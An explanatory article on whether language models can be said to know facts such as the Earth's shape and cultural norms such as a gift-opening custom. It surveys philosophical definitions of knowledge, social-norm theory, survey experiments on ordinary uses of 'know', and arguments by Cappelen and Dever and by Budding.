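# Whether language models know scientific facts and cultural norms

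## What it means to say that a language model knows something

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Most models that the public uses, including ChatGPT, have been trained further to answer as an assistant would. People readily say that these programs "know" things, such as that the Earth is round or that a host in some countries will put a present aside unopened. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such remarks are true, true in a special sense, or false. Some of the disagreement is about the machines, but a good deal of it is about the word "know", which covers several different things even when applied to people.

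The examples throughout are "the Earth is round" and "in this country gifts are not opened immediately on receipt", where "this country" stands for any place that has the custom. Each statement can be true or false, and a language model can produce either on request. But the gift custom consists entirely of what people in the country do and expect of one another, while the shape of the Earth does not depend on anyone's opinion.

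### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is an artificial neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, describes such a network as layers of simple connected units, with a number, called a weight, on each connection. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. Training consists of having the network predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. To write an answer, the program adds a probable next token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats.

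Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on text and code from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What shape is the Earth?", it may continue with more quiz questions. In posttraining, developers train it on examples of good replies, then use people's rankings of its answers to train it towards helpful, honest and harmless replies.

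When an assistant replies "the Earth is round", the content may come from the model's weights, from the prompt, or from a document fetched by a search. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. They do not contain a readable list of sentences, though models do memorise some passages word for word. The prompt is the text given to the model, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the developer. Many products also run a search before answering and add the passages they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval.

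Suppose a traveller asks a language model about the etiquette of giving presents and gets the right answer. The model may have learned the answer from many etiquette guides during training, or it may have found it in a page that the traveller pasted in or that a search had just retrieved. If the page was in the prompt, the model could have copied the answer from it, so the answer is poor evidence of what the model knew beforehand. Testing that requires turning off search and keeping the answer out of the question.

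Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in it. It leaves out posttraining, which adjusts the model for purposes other than prediction, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They are just as wary of inferring real ability from right answers. A model can pass a test because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training text, and then fail when somebody makes trivial changes to the test's wording.

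### Knowing that and knowing how

To say "the model knows that the Earth is round" is to attribute propositional knowledge to it, which is knowledge that something is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, philosophers distinguish this from acquaintance, such as Susan's knowing her friend Alyssa. They usually also distinguish it from knowing how to do something, for which Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, gives the examples of dancing the tango, solving an equation and riding a bike. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle argued against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts about it. Most philosophers long agreed with Ryle, since a person can study every fact about bicycles and still be unable to ride one. The question is now open again, and it matters for language models because so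 much of what they display is skill. A model that writes a tactful thank-you letter for a present has shown that it can do something, but it may not have shown that it knows any fact about presents.

"Know" is also factive, which means that nobody can know something false. A model that answered "the Earth is flat" every time, in every language, would still not know that the Earth is flat. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely. Many would have said they "knew" Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 American election, and the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such examples that the verb is not factive. Most other philosophers treat the examples as exaggeration. Because "know" is factive, what a model knows depends partly on the world and can change even when its weights don't. If a country drops its gift custom after the training text was collected, the model may keep giving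 the same answer with the same confidence, but it will no longer know what the custom is.

The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Susan knows that the Earth is round exactly when it is round, she believes that it is, and she has justification for her belief. The belief must be outright, which is closer to being sure of something than to thinking it likely. It is far from obvious what would count as outright belief in a language model, whose basic output is a set of probabilities for the next token. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief at all. Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who takes a history quiz convinced that he is guessing. Albert correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death and gets most of the other answers right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date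 but does not believe it. His critics reply that Albert either has a tacit belief or does not know the date. The case is relevant to language models because a run of correct answers is the only sign of knowledge that Albert gives.

The justification condition is meant to rule out luck. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists of. Internalists hold that it depends only on the subject's inner states, and in one common version only on those open to introspection. Externalists allow other factors to count, and reliabilists, who are one kind of externalist, look at whether the process that formed the belief tends to produce true beliefs. A language model might meet the condition on some topics and not others if a good track record is enough, but meeting it seems much harder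 if justification requires evidence that the subject can inspect.

Belief, truth and good grounds together seem not to be enough for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described the problem around the year 770. On a hot day, some travellers walk towards what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they arrive they happen to find water under a rock. They believed there was water there, had good grounds and were right, yet they did not know it, because only luck connected their grounds with the truth. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose short 1963 paper made them famous. Philosophers have since made many attempts to repair the definition, but none has won general acceptance. There is therefore no agreed definition for judging whether a language model knows something, and Fierro and colleagues, who address that question directly, use five.

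### What a cultural norm is

A cultural norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group follow, expect of one another and enforce by approval or disapproval. The most useful account here is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's, which defines norms by the expectations that sustain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives her two conditions. People have empirical expectations, meaning they believe that enough others conform in situations of the relevant kind. They also have normative expectations, meaning they believe that enough others expect them to conform and may penalise them if they do not. People who follow a norm prefer to comply if they hold these beliefs, and may stop complying if they lose them. In the gift example, the host puts the parcel aside because she believes that local hosts generally do so and that her guest thinks she should.

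These expectations separate a norm from a habit. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but nobody does it because others do, so tooth-brushing is not a norm in this sense. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone is seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. Avoiding others in this way makes sense only if a rule of sharing was still in force. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, make the same point about groups of artificial agents built on language models. When such agents all contribute to a common fund, the cause may be shared expectations, strategy or imitation, and the contributions look alike in each case.

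Unlike Bicchieri, Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors hold that a norm exists when a significant proportion of the group really have the corresponding attitudes, and a significant proportion know this. The two accounts can differ when people misjudge each other's attitudes. In a 1972 American study, all the landlords interviewed said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Suppose, similarly, that most hosts in a country would happily open a present at once, but each of them waits because she thinks everyone else finds it greedy. The country then has a norm against opening gifts at once on Bicchieri's account, but apparently not on Brennan's, because most hosts don't disapprove of it.

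Still, on both accounts, a claim about a norm is a claim about a population, and it is true or false whether or not the speaker likes the norm. One family that rips the paper off on the doorstep does not refute it, since neither account requires everyone to comply. However, the claim can stop being true in a way that "the Earth is round" cannot. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines the last person on Earth finding a broken chair. The chair still exists, but the norms do not, because nobody is left whose beliefs could sustain them.

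Claims that a language model knows a norm are also ambiguous. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that "norm" can mean a shared rule or merely the average behaviour of a group, and that people state norms sometimes as descriptions and sometimes as commands. Descriptions and commands are hard to tell apart. The paper classes as descriptive a rule from Singapore that one "must" always address the eldest in a household politely, which many readers would take for a command. Similarly, "Gifts are not opened immediately" is worded as a description, but a visitor will rightly take it as advice.

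### Stating a norm, following it and accepting it

Suppose three people are at a birthday party in a country where people don't open presents in front of the giver. A visiting anthropologist can explain the custom, but where she comes from, people open presents right away, and when someone hands her one, she starts opening it before she remembers. A six-year-old puts his presents on the sideboard without thinking and couldn't tell you that there is a rule. His grandmother thinks opening a present in front of the giver is shameful, and she says so when a cousin does it.

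The anthropologist has a true claim about the norm, which may count as propositional knowledge. The boy can follow the norm, which is a case of knowing how. The grandmother also accepts it, meaning that she treats it as a reason for her own conduct and for criticising other people's. Acceptance is not obviously a kind of knowledge, since someone can understand a rule perfectly and still think it silly.

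People often follow norms they do not accept. Bicchieri notes that someone may conform to a norm they do not value in order to avoid trouble, and gives the example of foreign women who cover their heads in a Muslim country. She adds that much conformity is automatic, a default that people learn from repeated situations and apply without deliberating. Endorsing a rule also does not guarantee that a person will keep it. Studies of honesty, which most people learn to value as children, tend to find no correlation between what people believe they ought to do and what they do. People's beliefs about what their group thinks is right predict their behaviour more reliably.

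The claim is the easiest of the three to test in a language model, since one can simply ask. Testing whether a model follows a norm takes more thought, because a chatbot receives no presents. Cheng and colleagues distinguish norms that govern people's dealings with each other from norms, such as those of politeness, that govern a person's exchange with the machine. A model can be polite or rude to its user directly, but it can follow the gift custom only indirectly, in the advice it gives or the stories it writes. Suppose a model is asked to plan a birthday party in the country concerned and schedules half an hour for opening presents in front of the guests. If it also states the custom correctly when asked, it is in the same position as the anthropologist. It is unclear what would count as acceptance, that is, as a model treating a norm as a reason. Some of those who deny that models know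 anything base their argument partly on the fact that models take no part in norms.

### The model, its users and the way people talk

Whether a language model knows that the Earth is round is a separate question from whether its users can learn it from the model. A passenger can learn from a railway timetable when a train leaves, although the timetable knows nothing. Likewise, a traveller might learn from a chatbot that the local custom is to leave presents wrapped, even if the chatbot knows nothing, provided that the answer is true and she has good grounds for relying on it. Those grounds depend on matters like the chatbot's record on similar questions and what she knows of that record. Conversely, even if a model does know something, a user who does not believe its correct answer has not learned it.

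Someone asked how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria would naturally count those who answer "Vienna", without asking why they believe it. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that "know" has a weak sense that requires only true belief, although most of them also accept a stronger sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Much everyday talk about what a chatbot knows probably uses this weak sense. Such talk is a poor basis for a theory of machine minds, because people use "know" loosely enough to say they "knew" who would win the 2016 election even when they were wrong.

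Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever nonetheless think that the way people ordinarily talk about language models is evidence that the models have beliefs. As Millière and Buckner report their argument, people literally and consistently say that language models answer questions, and people's everyday judgements about what counts as an answer are as trustworthy with models as with humans. The argument continues that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so if we are justified in saying that a model answers questions, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions. Someone who regards "answering" as a convenient figure of speech will not accept the first premise, that people mean it literally. The main subject here is whether the model itself knows something, and what its users can learn and how people describe it are relevant only where they bear on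 that.

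## Definitions of knowledge applied to language models

One way to examine whether a language model knows something is to compare what different definitions of knowledge imply. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) applied five definitions in *Defining Knowledge*, starting from the question of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 truly "knows" that the Earth is round. On this approach, the answer depends on which definition is used. They also found that computer scientists use the word "knowledge" inconsistently. A common test gives a model the opening "Lionel Messi plays for" and counts the completion "Inter Miami" as knowledge, but a correct completion alone is not enough under any of the five definitions.

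### Five definitions and how to test for them

Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief. He saw justification as a means of reaching the truth, not as part of knowledge itself. A lucky guess still does not count as knowledge, because Sartwell's notion of belief demands more than a guess. Fierro and colleagues turn this notion into a coherence requirement. A model believes a statement in the full sense only if it also believes what follows from the statement and does not believe a contradiction.

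Their example is the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose he plays for Inter Miami and a model says so. He then presumably lives in Miami, so a tester would next ask the model where he resides. If the model answers "Miami", it passes this check and the tester can go on to others, such as which country he works in, but it fails if it answers "Barcelona", where Messi spent most of his career. A model might make this mistake because much older text connects Messi with Barcelona, and it may have learned about his new club without learning what follows from it. Under the coherence requirement, a model that fails this check does not know that Messi plays for Inter Miami, even though it named the right club.

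That seems too strict even for people. A fan who watches every Inter Miami match might, if asked in a hurry, say that Messi lives in Barcelona. Most of us would say that she knows his club but is wrong about his home. A player is also only likely to live in the city his club is named after, so a model that named a neighbouring town might still be coherent.

There is a technical difficulty too. In the logical appendix to *Defining Knowledge*, the rule for full belief amounts to this, with B for "believes":

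B(p) → ((p → q) → B(q))

In standard logic, "if p then q" is true whenever q is true, whatever p is. Read that way, the rule implies that a model that believes anything must believe every truth. The rule needs a narrower "if" that holds only between related statements. Fierro and colleagues mention logics of this kind, but in connection with a different definition.

They illustrate their test protocols with the platypus, beginning by asking Llama 3, a model from Meta, what a mammal is. The platypus is a good choice because it is a mammal that lays eggs. If a model states that all mammals bear live young, that the platypus is a mammal, and that it lays eggs, its answers contradict each other. A tester who asked only whether the platypus is a mammal would miss the contradiction.

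Fierro and colleagues cite Robert Nozick for the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. They count a model's true belief as justified if the model is interpretable enough for someone to find out, at least in part, why it gives its answer. Tracing the answer to particular training documents or steps of the computation would be better evidence than asking the model for its reasons, though much more work. A model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

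Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is a basic state that nobody can define by adding conditions to belief. This view gives testers few criteria to apply. Fierro and colleagues introduce a separate logical symbol for this kind of knowledge, require it to be consistent and to extend from premises to the conclusions that follow from them, and leave further details open. A tester would presumably have to find an internal state that separates what a model knows from what it merely treats as probable. It is hard to see how anyone would recognise that state without already having a definition of knowledge.

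Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge by its origin in intellectual virtues, such as carefulness and open-mindedness. Under this definition, one correct reply about the shape of the Earth would be weak evidence that a model knows the fact. A tester would have to examine how training shaped the model's answers and how well it answers questions across the whole subject.

Under the remaining definition, for which Fierro and colleagues cite J. L. Austin, a model knows a statement if the statement is useful in practice, the model believes it, and the model will probably believe whatever follows from it. They propose to measure usefulness by the model's error rate on relevant tests. For "probably", they suggest, for example, a probability above 0.95. A model would then have to accept at least 39 of 40 consequences of Messi's playing for Inter Miami, so one mistake about where he lives would be allowed.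 The model that put Messi in Barcelona could therefore know his club on the Austin definition but not on Sartwell's.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists to compare which definitions the two groups preferred and whether they thought language models can know things. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists and contacts at other universities. Respondents first answered questions about their familiarity with language models and epistemology. Then they read an example, rated informal versions of the five definitions on a scale of agreement, and answered questions about whether models know. A group of volunteers this small cannot represent either profession. The informal wording also matters, because a philosopher can agree that knowledge requires justification without agreeing that a partly interpretable model has justification.

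### Whether the definitions fit the philosophers

Nozick is an odd choice to represent justified true belief. He is best known for an account that has no justification condition at all, and "Knowledge and Scepticism", the text that Fierro and colleagues cite, belongs to that account. In place of justification, he required that a belief track the truth. On his view, a person knows that something is so if it is so, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold:

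- if it were not so, the person would not believe it;
- if it were so in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

Nozick added that the person must use the same method in the imagined circumstances as in the real ones. His example is a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. She still knows that he is well, because if he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

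The logic that Fierro and colleagues use fits Nozick's account no better than the definition does. They build on S4, a standard system in which anyone who knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. Nozick denied this. He thought a person can know that she has hands without knowing that she is not a brain in a vat being fed illusions, because if she were one, she would still believe that she was not. Similarly, a model might track the shape of the Earth without tracking whether its training text is a hoax.

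Williamson holds that knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever is known is true, but the appendix does not apply this principle to its symbol for his kind of knowledge. As the appendix is written, a model could "know" in this sense that the Earth is flat, provided that this was consistent with its other knowledge. The appendix also leaves open whether a model that knows something must know that it knows it, whereas Williamson argued that people can know things without knowing that they do.

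The treatment of virtue relies on another philosopher, Ernest Sosa, who defines an intellectual virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error". A language model could have such a quality, because a good enough track record would show it. For Zagzebski, an intellectual virtue also includes a desire for truth that motivates the person to think carefully. Someone could accept that a model is very accurate about astronomy and still deny that it wants to get astronomy right. Austin took a different approach in his best-known remark about knowledge, comparing saying "I know" to making a promise, because the speaker gives others their word.

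Because of these mismatches, a result under one of the five labels is not a result about the philosopher's own theory, though the definition may still be worth testing. The formulas in the appendix also give only necessary conditions for a model to know something, not sufficient ones.

"Partly interpretable" is a poor reading of "justified". To interpret a model is to explain why it gives an answer, and the explanation may show that the answer has no justification. Suppose researchers traced every step by which a model came to answer "the Earth is round", and found that it gives the same answer for any object whose name begins with E. The model would be thoroughly interpretable, but its answer would be correct only by luck. Justification also doesn't require interpretability. People had justified beliefs long before anybody could examine a brain, and a reliabilist would say that a reliable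 model can have them even if nobody can look inside it. An internalist would not accept interpretability as justification either, since grounds that only an outside researcher can find are not available to the model. Interpretability is better understood as a way to find out whether a model's answer has good grounds.

### Tracking the shape of the Earth and the gift custom

Nozick's own account is easier to apply to a language model than the version of justified true belief named after him, because it does not require deciding what a model's justification consists of. It still requires accepting that a model's settled answers can stand in for beliefs.

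If the Earth were not round, navigators and surveyors would have made different measurements, and the books and articles about them would differ too. A model trained on those texts would presumably not answer "round". The model's answer therefore seems to meet the first of Nozick's two conditions, but only because many people measured the Earth and wrote down what they found. Researchers could train a model on altered text to test whether its answer depends on the text, but this would not test whether the text depends on the facts, which is up to the writers. It is also hard to be confident about what anyone would write if the Earth were not round, because gravity pulls any body of that size into a roughly round shape, and a world where that didn't happen would be very unlike ours.

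Nozick's other condition requires a model to keep giving the right answer when the fact stays the same but the prompt changes. A model that knows the Earth is round should still say so if the user rewords the question or insists that the Earth is flat. Experiments can test whether models do this.

It is much easier to imagine the country without the gift custom. If people there had given it up last year, a model trained on older text would still report it. Nozick's account might therefore deny that the model knows the custom today, even though the custom is still in force and the model's answer is correct. This is stricter than factivity, under which the model loses its knowledge only when the custom actually ends.

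If the custom is centuries old and nobody shows any sign of dropping it, the possibility that the country never had it may be more relevant than the possibility that it disappeared. If the country had never had the custom, the etiquette guides would not have described it, and a model that learned from them would not report it. But some models may have been trained on little text about the country and may rely on what they learned about its neighbours. Such a model would give the same answer whether or not the country had the custom, so it does not track the custom even if the answer is right.

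An emigrant who left the country ten years ago and has not spoken to anyone there since is in much the same position as a model with old training text. A model that searches recent pages before it answers uses a different method, as does an emigrant who phones her sister back home. Both may track the custom as long as their sources are up to date.

### What people ordinarily call knowledge

How people ordinarily use the word "know" might show which definition they have in mind when they say a chatbot knows something. Psychologists have studied how people apply the word to other people, but their results conflict.

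Starmans and Friedman (2012), in *The folk conception of knowledge*, gave short stories to US adults recruited online. In one, Peter leaves his watch on a table and goes to take a shower. A burglar steals the watch and puts an identical one in its place. This is a Gettier case, since Peter's belief that there is a watch on the table is true only by luck. 72% of participants said that Peter "really knows" there is a watch there, rather than "only thinks" so. 88% chose "really knows" when asked about a book that the burglar had left alone, and 11% did when the burglar had replaced the watch with a dollar bill, which made Peter's belief false.

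Justification also affected participants' answers. In another story, Jane puts a $20 bill in the till of her bookshop and goes into the back room, and an employee swaps the bill for a newer one. When Jane had locked the till and been away for only a few minutes, 70% of participants said she knew there was a $20 bill in it, compared with 25% when she had left it wide open for half an hour. Starmans and Friedman concluded that the ordinary concept of knowledge is roughly justified true belief, without the exception that philosophers make for Gettier cases.

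They did find that one kind of luck makes people less likely to say that someone knows something. Corey puts a quarter dated 1936 in his piggy bank, and his roommate removes it, but the bank happens to contain another 1936 quarter he had never noticed. In this case, 67% of participants said Corey knew there was a 1936 quarter in the bank. When the coin he put in only looked like a 1936 quarter and was really from 1938, the figure fell to 30%. People seem to want the original evidence to be genuine, even if the facts later change without the person noticing.

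Suppose, similarly, that a language model learned the gift custom from an accurate old guidebook, and the country has since dropped the custom and taken it up again. Or suppose the model learned it from a travel writer who generalized from one shy host to the whole country and happened to be right. If people judged the model as they judged Corey, most would say that it knew the custom in the first case but not in the second. This is a guess, because Starmans and Friedman's characters were all human and the coin experiment had only 43 participants.

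The wording of the question has a large effect in such experiments. Starmans and Friedman describe two earlier studies of a Gettier case about whether Bob knows that a colleague owns an American car. When asked whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" this, 26% of Western students said he knew. When a later researcher asked whether he knows or does not know it, 42% of North American participants said he did. In *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues tested a case in which a driver looks at the only real barn in an area full of barn façades. Participants credited the driver with knowledge, though less readily than in plain cases, and older participants were less inclined to do so.

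*Justified True Belief revisited*, by Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment that gives a different picture of what people require for knowledge. The researchers recruited 1,295 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and political affiliation, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and judged whether he "knows" that a certain astrophysical phenomenon exists, or that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain about it, and how good his grounds were, from several high-quality studies to talk among a few political friends.

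Steve's confidence mattered most. Describing him as uncertain lowered the chance that a participant would say he knows by 42 percentage points, and making the claim false lowered it by 18. Weaker grounds lowered it by less than 9 points on either topic, and on climate change none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants said that Steve knew a false claim about half the time when he was confident, but said that he knew a true claim backed by strong scientific evidence only 31% of the time when he was uncertain. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the ordinary standard for knowledge requires strong belief but treats truth as optional.

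That half is hard to reconcile with the 11% in Starmans and Friedman's study, though the questions probably explain some of the gap. Starmans and Friedman's participants could answer "only thinks", which is an obvious choice for someone whose belief is false. Fischer and colleagues' participants read that a phenomenon does not exist, then had to answer yes or no to whether Steve knows that it exists. "No" could suggest that it exists and Steve hasn't heard of it, so some may have chosen "yes" just to report that he was convinced. The participants also judged sixteen near-identical descriptions in a row, which may have drawn their attention to the most vivid difference, Steve's confidence. The sample was smaller than the 1,440 the researchers calculated they needed. This is unlikely to matter for the large effect of confidence, but it makes the small effects of justification less certain.

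Other researchers doubt that people think knowledge requires belief. Suppose a student rejects modern astronomy on religious grounds but has mastered the textbook and gets full marks in the exam. It is natural to say she knows that, according to the textbook, the Earth goes round the Sun. Some people would say she simply knows that the Earth goes round the Sun. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, described five cases in which they think someone plausibly knows something without definitely believing it, and reported that a fair number of ordinary people agree this can happen. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, added four studies and proposed that belief requires mental assent while knowledge does not.

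This need not contradict the finding about Steve, because Steve voiced doubt, whereas the student can always give the answer on the exam. The student's case matters for language models because much of the resistance to saying that they know things is resistance to saying that they believe things. If Murray and colleagues are right, a person could say that a model knows the Earth is round without attributing any belief to it. Philosophers who hold that knowledge entails belief could reply that this person is using "know" loosely.

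People may also misjudge how they use the word "know". *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* tested 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages, to see whether people set a higher standard for knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. They did when asked how much evidence somebody would need in order to know, but not when asked whether somebody with a fixed amount of evidence knows. So a survey that asked people what an AI system would need in order to know something might not predict when they would say that it knows.

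Research on how people regard chatbots gives only indirect evidence about how they use the word "know". *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites recent surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious. People who think that a program has experiences will probably also say that it knows the shape of the Earth, but many others might say so without thinking that it feels anything. If people judge chatbots as Fischer and colleagues' participants judged Steve, whether they say that a chatbot "knows" something will depend more on how confident it sounds than on how accurate it is.

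*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants watched one of three short informational videos about language models, or no video. As the title indicates, presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. This is a difficulty for Cappelen and Dever's argument from ordinary talk, because it suggests that some of that talk reflects how the models have been presented to people.

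## The case that language models know

The case that models know things rests on more than how people talk about chatbots. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) begin with what a model does in conversation. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers correctly, and they take this and countless similar exchanges as good evidence that ChatGPT knows things. Other philosophers look for evidence in the internal states that produce a model's answers.

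### The argument from behaviour

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent that can know, believe, want and plan, a claim they call the Whole Hog Thesis. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that people who attribute mental states to language models often argue for one kind of state at a time. Cappelen and Dever argue for the whole set together because they think evidence for any one state strengthens the case for the rest. They leave out consciousness, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

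Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions, answers them, tells jokes and corrects itself. For example, if it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and changes its answer. They then add general principles that link such abilities to states of mind. One is that anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions about a topic knows things about that topic. Another is that anything that knows something also believes it. They conclude that ChatGPT knows, and therefore believes, that Paris is the capital of France.

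This argument moves from knowledge to belief, so a sceptic cannot block it simply by asking for proof of belief first. Someone who thinks that Radford's quiz contestant Albert knows the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it could accept that ChatGPT knows the capital of France without also accepting that ChatGPT has a belief about it.

Testers have to vary their questions because a single correct answer may be a memorised sentence. For the gift custom, a tester might ask whether a guest should expect the host to open the parcel, what it means if the host puts it aside, and whether saying "go on, open it" would help. If a model got all of these right, it would be hard to argue that the model was repeating a line from a guidebook.

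Cappelen and Dever claim that if a language model can answer questions about something, it is reasonable to infer that the model knows it, and that overturning this inference would take strong contrary evidence. They do not claim that knowledge consists in being able to answer questions. People make the same inference about one another. They accept that a neighbour knows the capital of France without examining her brain, and anyone who demands more of a language model should explain why.

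A common reason for denying that language models know things is that they "just" continue text, which is close to the redescription fallacy. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and still has value. The objector would have to show that text prediction explains everything a model does without any mention of understanding or answering. As far as Cappelen and Dever are aware, nobody knows how to show this for language models or for human brains.

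Objectors also point to the strange mistakes that models make. Cappelen and Dever answer that children invent things and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. They also imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because humans cannot recall what happened 742 days ago. These comparisons support the claim that models have minds better than the claim that they have knowledge. A child who makes up facts about dinosaurs has a mind but does not know much about dinosaurs. Cappelen and Dever's own principle requires reliable answers, so a model's mistakes about a topic count against its knowing that topic, even if they are not evidence that it has no beliefs.

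A machine might also behave well without knowing anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a computer that converses intelligently by looking up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. It would pass any test of varied questions, yet it is hard to believe it would know anything. Millière and Buckner point out that language models differ because they write text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. This reply seems right, but it depends on how models work as well as how they behave.

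Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can settle what it thinks, because researchers supply the labels for what they find there. If a group of artificial neurons responds most strongly to an image resembling a dog's snout, researchers might label it "snout" and conclude that the network recognises dogs by their snouts. But if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, it would not follow that she was thinking about Argentina. Failing to find a state would not prove much either. A speaker might follow the rules of grammar by using shortcuts that years of correction had brought into line with those rules. Someone watching her brain would find only the shortcuts, even though she was following the rules.

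These examples are a strong objection to inferring a state's meaning from a correlation, but a weaker one to experiments in which researchers change the state and the model's answers change as the supposed meaning predicts.

The claim that ChatGPT answers questions is more open to challenge than Cappelen and Dever allow. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which discusses their view critically, accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, someone who says "it answered me" may already be assuming that the chatbot has a mind.

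Cappelen and Dever rely on this observation to answer objections, so it matters a good deal how secure it is. Suppose a critic argues that desire requires pleasure, that models feel no pleasure, and that models therefore have no desires. Cappelen and Dever first dispute the link. If the link holds, they say, we should conclude that models do have some form of pleasure, since there is independent evidence that they have desires. They could treat almost any proposed requirement for knowledge in the same way. But a critic who finds it more obvious that a chatbot feels nothing than that it literally wants or answers anything will reason in the opposite direction, from the absence of pleasure to the absence of desire.

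In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet the requirements of existing theories of mind. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. In their view, models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the model writes. Some of these states also mirror the structure of what they represent, as with colours and directions. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and it is an open question whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation for them.

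### Tacit knowledge of the capital of France

Even if a model represents the world, its states may not amount to knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that some of them may be tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. Older AI programs such as Cyc had explicit knowledge because they answered questions by retrieving the relevant statement from a database that programmers had given them. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. A network that can tell cats from dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its correct answers do not show which rule, if either, it uses.

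The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Many different sets of rules can describe the same speech, so Quine asked what makes one of them the set the speaker actually follows. Davies's answer is that a system tacitly knows a rule if something inside it causes the pattern of behaviour that the rule describes. In 1990 he set out three constraints for this and concluded that the kind of neural network that includes language models could not meet them all, but Budding thinks language models can.

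The first constraint, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to mean something, though the states in between need not mean anything to a human observer. Language models meet this constraint easily. "The capital of France is" and "France has its capital in the city of" are meaningful prompts, and "Paris" is a meaningful answer. The prompts also form a pattern, because they are different ways of asking for the same fact.

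Causal systematicity is the most demanding of the three. It requires a single mechanism inside the system, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", to produce the whole pattern. A network that had memorised "Paris" separately for each wording of the question would give the same answers as a network that used one mechanism for all of them, but it would not tacitly know that Paris is the capital of France. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by interfering with them. Changing the shared mechanism should change the answer to every question about the capital of France without affecting answers about the capital of Spain, whereas changing one memorised pair should affect only one wording.

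The remaining constraint, syntactic structure, concerns how the right prompts trigger the mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to a physical property of the input rather than to grammar. An example is a pattern of activity that all prompts about the capital of France share and other prompts lack. Davies thought that neural networks don't meet this constraint because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Without a shared pattern, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles both phrases.

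Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings have nearby positions, so different wordings of the question about France should start close together and follow similar paths through the network.

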